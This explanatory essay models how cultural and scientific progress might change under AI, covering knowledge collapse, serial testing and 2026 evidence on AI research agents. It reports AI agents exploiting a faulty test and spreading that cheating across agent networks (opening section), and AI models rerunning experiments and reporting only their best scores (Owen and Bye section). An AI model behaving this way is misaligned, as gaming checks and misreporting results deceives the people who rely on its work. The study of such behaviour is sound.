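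Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they warned that the test was faulty. Warnings worked less well once a cheat had been accepted into the record. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated when warned under those conditions.

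Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Gaps in the notes kept most of the bad habit from being passed on, but they might block a good one too.

Models differ greatly in how easily they pick up cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Many of the detailed results come from one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other models or kinds of work.

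The agents on the German wikis copied one another in a more general way. De Marzo and colleagues found that if two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. Agents chose words in a similar way. If ρ is the share of uses on a page that already take one of two competing forms, the chance that the next agent uses that form is

a + (1 − a − b)ρ

where a is the chance of writing the form after seeing only the other one, and b is the reverse. For terms coined on the wiki, such as "#4" or "R4" for the fourth question, a + b averages 0.09. By this rule, if one page begins with "#4" and another with "R4", the share of "#4" after 100 uses will be about 68 percentage points higher on the first page, on average. For typographic habits, such as capitalising "confirmed", a + b averages 0.28 and the gap is about 30 points, because agents more often write what they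 would have written anyway.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first could steer a whole population of such agents. That seems right for names and wording. But "#4" is no better or worse than "R4", so agents lost nothing by copying whichever label they saw. The analysis doesn't test whether they would copy a wrong answer when a correct one was equally visible.

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), some choices were better than others, and language-model agents copied more often than people or statistical search programs did. But among these agents the correlation between copying and performance was only 0.25, compared with 0.87–0.90 for two of the statistical programs. The language models seem to have copied other players' positions with too little regard for how good those positions were. Accurate copying helps much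 less if agents are bad at choosing whom to copy.

### When good advice weakens human learning

AI systems also depend on knowledge that people produce, and good AI advice may give people less reason to produce it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to understand both the disease and the patient's condition. When people put effort into learning, they produce both kinds of knowledge, but their own reward comes from handling the case better. Their additions to general knowledge mostly benefit others, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online.

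An AI system that gives accurate advice about the particular case makes that effort less worthwhile. People then make better decisions in the short run but add less to general knowledge. Let X be the precision of a community's general knowledge, K the precision that people's learning adds in one period, and D the amount by which the world changes. The next period's precision is

X_next = 1/(1/(X + K) + D)

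If D = 0.1 and X = 5, people have to add K = 5 to keep X at 5. If they stop learning, X falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2. The old knowledge becomes less useful as new diseases, treatments or financial products appear, even if nobody forgets any of it and every copy is exact.

General knowledge also makes learning about one's own case more useful. When general knowledge shrinks, the reward for learning falls, and people learn even less. Whether this decline continues to zero depends on ε, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When X is small, halving it cuts the reward for learning to about 71% of its previous level and the effort needed to maintain X to 25%.

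| ε | Effort people still make after X halves | Effort needed to maintain the new X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 25% |

If ε is below 4, people make more than enough effort to keep a small stock of knowledge from disappearing. More accurate AI advice lowers the level at which general knowledge settles but doesn't cause a self-reinforcing collapse. If ε is above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it. One that starts with enough can keep a high level, as long as AI accuracy stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, every community's general knowledge shrinks toward zero, however much it had at first.

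An ε of 4 is high, since it means a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate ε for any real field. They suggest that effort responds less where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical training does.

Total collapse in the basic model also depends on the assumptions that knowledge of a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, that people can't be rewarded for what they contribute to others, and that AI creates no general knowledge of its own. The last assumption is weak in fields such as games and formal mathematics, where a program can check whether an AI system's discovery is correct. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add general knowledge independently of people, the stock of general knowledge no longer fell to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduced it.

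Some studies found that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell as people turned to AI tools. Other research found a similar pattern on Wikipedia for subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings support the claim that people contribute less to shared knowledge when they can ask an AI system. They don't establish that the total amount of shared knowledge is shrinking, because some of the missing posts might have repeated existing answers.

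In the model, people are best off when AI advice has limited accuracy, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider rules that would deliberately make it less precise. Sharing human knowledge more widely helps without reducing accuracy, because each person's effort then benefits more people and makes further learning more worthwhile. But the AI accuracy a community can tolerate before collapse rises slowly with the number of people who pool their knowledge. In very large communities, this limit grows with the logarithm of that number, so squaring the number only about doubles the limit.

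## Which limits on progress remain when nothing is lost

AI systems still lose whatever they fail to save, so no real system has a loss rate of zero. Setting the loss rate to zero in the models separates the limits caused by forgetting from those with other causes. The results are inferences from the equations, since the modellers were writing about people and mostly didn't consider zero loss.

Even when copying is accurate, an invention disappears if nobody learns it before its inventor dies. To keep everything, a society also needs a lasting record that anyone can use, such as a file with many backups.

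### The models without loss

With a constant rate of invention and no loss, the number of traits never levels off, but it grows only in a straight line.

When no traits are lost, population size matters only for finding new ones. Extra people help less when they are all searching for the same things. Suppose 100 inventions are within reach and each person finds one at random. Ten people will find nine or ten different inventions, 100 people about 63, and 1,000 people almost certainly all of them. In Fogarty and colleagues' model, where a population can think of only a fixed number of traits, a small population would end up with as many as a large one but take longer.

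In Henrich's model, exact copying leaves skill standing still, because lucky variation in copying was its only source of improvement. Progress then requires deliberate experiments. Suppose a file preserves the master's technique and N people experiment with it. Their results vary as learners' results did before, so a typical attempt falls α short of the master, with a spread of β. But if every attempt is worse than the original, people can go back to the file. On average, the best available skill rises in each generation by

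β × ∫₀ᶜ (1 − e^(−t))/t dt, where c = N e^(−α/β)

Here c is roughly the number of attempts per generation that beat the master. When c is small, the gain is about βc, so doubling the number of experimenters doubles progress. The table gives the changes in units of β for a skill with α/β of 9, which needs about 4,550 learners in Henrich's original model.

| Learners or experimenters | Change per generation if only living people teach | Change if the best technique is on file |
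|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.1 | +0.001 |
| 500 | −2.2 | +0.06 |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | +0.12 |
| 5,000 | +0.1 | +0.53 |
| 50,000 | +2.4 | +2.4 |

When copying loses nothing, there is no critical population size below which skill declines. In a group of ten, someone would surpass the master only about once in 800 generations, but the group wouldn't lose any skill in the meantime. With 50,000 people, lossless copying makes no difference, because someone surpasses the master in almost every generation anyway. This assumes that people can tell a better technique from a worse one, which requires testing.

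If existing traits lead to new ones and nothing is lost, the number of traits grows exponentially, even if new traits arise slowly. For example, a population might start with no traits and gain 2 seed traits a year, plus 0.005 a year for each trait it already has. With a 1% annual loss rate, it has 346 traits after 400 years and levels off at 400. Without loss, it has about 2,560 after 400 years and keeps growing.

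The threshold for combination also disappears. In the earlier illustration, a culture needed more than 50 traits for its combinations to outpace its losses. Without loss, a culture that starts with 40 traits grows faster and faster, and mathematically its number of traits becomes infinite after 25 years. A culture that starts with two traits takes 500 years. But people still have to try the combinations. With a limit of 5,000 tests a year, the culture earlier stopped growing at 200 traits. Without loss, it can grow forever under the same limit, but by at most 10 traits a year.

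Mesoudi's ceiling of 198 traits remains, because his model already assumed no loss. It disappears only if learning takes no time. Someone who could learn everything known instantly would have the full budget of 1,000 units left for invention, enough for 100 attempts at 10 units each. If half succeed, each generation adds 50 traits, reaching 500 after ten generations instead of 189.

Some limits would remain even if a population never lost a trait. Lewis and Laland's population would still stop at ten traits if it could neither modify nor combine them. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups would still converge on one path. In Winters's simulation, agents that could only join old solutions together made no progress when they inherited everything, so perfect retention might even make this problem worse.

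### Thirty discoveries in a row

When nothing is lost, progress can still be slow because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a field has 30 discoveries to make, each impossible without the one before. For each discovery, a researcher spends three years learning what came before, one year finding the next idea and one year testing it. The series takes 30 × 5 = 150 years.

If researchers could copy all earlier knowledge instantly, the series would take 60 years. If they could also find ideas 100 times faster, it would take just over 30 years, nearly all of it testing. The total is the same whichever change comes first, but finding ideas faster saves much less time on its own than instant copying does.

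| Assumption | Years learning | Years finding ideas | Years testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Ideas found 100 times faster | 90 | 0.3 | 30 | 120 |
| Instant copying | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Instant copying and ideas 100 times faster | 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, with half the tests replaced by simulations 100 times faster | 0 | 0.3 | 15 | 15 |
| The same, with all the tests replaced | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

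Making thinking a million times faster rather than 100 times faster would save less than four months. Replacing half of the tests with fast simulations would save 15 years and bring the overall speed-up to almost tenfold.

But simulations can be wrong, and here each discovery builds on the last. If each simulated test has a 5% chance of approving a false result, the chance that 15 of them are all correct is 46%. Later real tests may expose a mistake, but researchers may then have to redo several steps.

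Testing ideas in parallel helps when many of them fail. The table assumes that every idea passes its test. Suppose instead that only one in five does, and that researchers already copy instantly and think 100 times faster. If they test one idea at a time, each discovery needs five tests on average and the series takes about 150 years again. If they test ten at once, at least one passes 89% of the time, and the series takes about 34 years. Testing 20 at once cuts it to just under 31 years. More laboratories can't bring it below 30 years, because each round of tests has to finish before anyone knows what to try next.

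The minimum time depends on the length of the longest chain of prerequisites, not on the number of discoveries. If the 30 discoveries form three separate chains of ten, three teams can finish in about ten years.

Learning time may also grow with the field instead of staying at three years. If each earlier discovery takes 0.2 years to learn, the series takes 147 years, close to the original figure, but the time per discovery rises from two years at the start to nearly eight at the end. Instant copying would then save little time at first and much more as discoveries accumulate.

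All these durations are invented. For real research, the questions are which stage takes the most time now and how much of it AI has already removed.

### Finding ideas and testing them in 2026

If AI makes ideas easier to produce but not easier to test, untested ideas should pile up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

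A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow without discovery slowing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI raises the number it thinks of each year from 12 to 20. The backlog then grows by ten a year instead of two, but the laboratory still runs ten tests. It may even discover more, because it can choose from a longer list. If better choices raise the share of tested hypotheses that pass from 20% to 40%, discoveries double from two a year to four.

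Generating many hypotheses is easier than finding a good one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train language models. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen this method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

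On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from the human method. But it also made training much slower, and after adjusting for that and excluding inflated results, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even when the method has no effect. In Henrich's model, the best of many learners really is better, and the next generation can copy that improvement, but nobody can build on a score that was high by chance. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, so the models had added to the work of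 testing.

Knowing the answer didn't fully solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training, still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye infer that progress is limited by carrying out ideas as well as by having them. Instant copying removes all the learning time in the 30-step illustration, but these models probably already had the idea and still couldn't use it well. The evidence comes from one invention in one field, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

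*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two other cases, in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who graded the work, rejected both results. According to the post, agents have made much more progress on tasks where success is easy to verify than on this kind of research.

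OpenAI has measured how often agents finish the ordinary tasks that make up its research. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), groups these tasks by the time a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

| Research tasks given to agents | Completed without human help in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
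|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

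Suppose a project consists of three-hour tasks that must be done in order, and a person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails. Even if agents worked instantly, a 23% success rate would make the project only 1.3 times as fast. A 46% success rate would cut the average task from 3 hours to 1.6, making the project less than twice as fast, while a 90% rate would make it ten times as fast. Eliminating the last few failures therefore speeds up a project much more than eliminating the first few. A researcher who runs many agents on unrelated tasks can gain far more than this, but mostly by doing more things rather than by finishing one series sooner.

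OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. AI experiments run on computing power, so the answers suggest that these researchers would find it harder to give up experiments than staff, though a hypothetical question is weak evidence. In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI said that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. People at the company still choose which ideas and results to pursue.

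These figures may soon be out of date. In November, the evaluation organisation METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### When a test takes a day

Some mathematical results can be tested quickly and with little human effort. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

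The communities had to check more than whether the code ran. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the statement experts had already vetted in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Several checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted it. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false result.

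For the 30 discoveries, a test that took a year now takes a day, so 30 tests in a row would take a month. Nearly all the remaining time would go into finding the proofs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Anthropic's Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The files also prove a more general version of the conjecture, for a family of related functions.

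Learning is still necessary, however. Alpöge released the proof without a paper explaining it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains its new ideas. Other mathematicians can use the theorem immediately without understanding why it is true, but a person or an AI system would have to understand any methods in the proof that could help solve other problems well enough to adapt them.

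Most sciences have nothing like Lean, which lets a computer check that a theorem follows from its assumptions. To find out whether a drug is safe, for example, researchers have to give it to patients and wait.

### How far can the pace rise?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, starting soon after AI systems match human researchers. One reason they give is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do has been growing hundreds of times faster. Once the two are about equal, total research effort would start to rise very quickly.

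They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so 100 times as many produce only about 30 times as much. New ideas also get harder to find. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. If S is research effort and A is the level of technology, their model makes the growth rate of technology proportional to

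S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Because ideas get harder to find, keeping up that pace for ten years requires effort to grow by 40% a year, which is another factor of 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in a decade, enough in this model for more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

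In a footnote to their paper, they acknowledge that serial experiments are a serious problem for this calculation. Researchers can divide up some tasks, but beyond that, extra researchers have to wait for experiments that must follow one another. In the footnote's model, the growth rate is therefore proportional to the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold increase raises the growth rate from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or about 13-fold. With the power of 0.75, the same increase would at first speed up progress almost 180,000-fold.

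The logarithmic version just reaches the tenfold speed-up needed for a century of progress in a decade, but it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case no longer seems clear once this is included. Neither formula is based on a measurement of how much research has to happen in sequence. The choice between them matters more than whether effort grows a thousandfold or a millionfold.

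MacAskill and Moorhouse still think such delays won't prevent the speed-up. They expect abundant AI labour to design far more informative experiments and learn more from existing data. Simulations could replace many physical tests in fields such as materials science and robotics, and robots could run many of the others. AI researchers could also learn a new field more deeply than a human could in a lifetime, and apply what they know across many fields.

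They add that slow fields don't set the overall pace. Progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could raise the average even if medicine and particle physics made none. This reply works for fields that develop separately, but less well for a series that runs through several fields, because a new treatment that needs ten theorems and ten clinical trials has to wait for the trials. They also note in another footnote that averaging across fields can mislead in economic terms, since an industry that becomes much more productive may shrink as a share of the economy.

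In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slower. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from people adopting those products, which happens at human speed. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that adoption limits the pace of innovation itself. He says AI systems have already learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. Developers learn from each round of use what to fix before the next, so each round works like a test in the 30-step series.

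Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that tasks that are easy to turn into benchmarks tend to be unlike the complicated, context-dependent work professionals do, so rapid gains on benchmarks can exaggerate progress in practice. The 2026 evidence partly fits this. AI has advanced furthest where a computer can check the answer, and Owen and Bye's agents did poorly when they had to invent something themselves. But that task also had a numerical score, so ease of measurement can't be the only factor.

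Narayanan also cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. By his figures, this would raise labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, a 25% gain during the hours when people use it. The usage figure comes from August 2024 and is weak evidence for conditions at the end of 2026. It also measures how widely people use AI, and a few laboratories could use AI to speed up research a great deal even if most workers hardly used it.

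The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology can have gradual effects at first, or even transform society slowly, and still be radically unlike any earlier one. Its arrival may also be predictable without being smooth. This is a fair objection to calling AI normal, but it doesn't remove the speed limit that Narayanan describes, since oliviahelens concedes that the change could be slow.

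Much of the dispute is about how many tests must be run one after another in the physical world. In the 30-step illustration, even with instant copying and thinking 100 times faster, a tenfold speed-up requires fast simulations to replace about half the tests. That already looks achievable in software and mathematics, but nobody has shown it for drugs or for products that improve mainly through use. Recording how long research in each field takes to get from each hypothesis to a tested result would provide better evidence. If AI can design much better experiments, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, that time should fall or each test should answer more questions, even where the backlog of hypotheses is growing.
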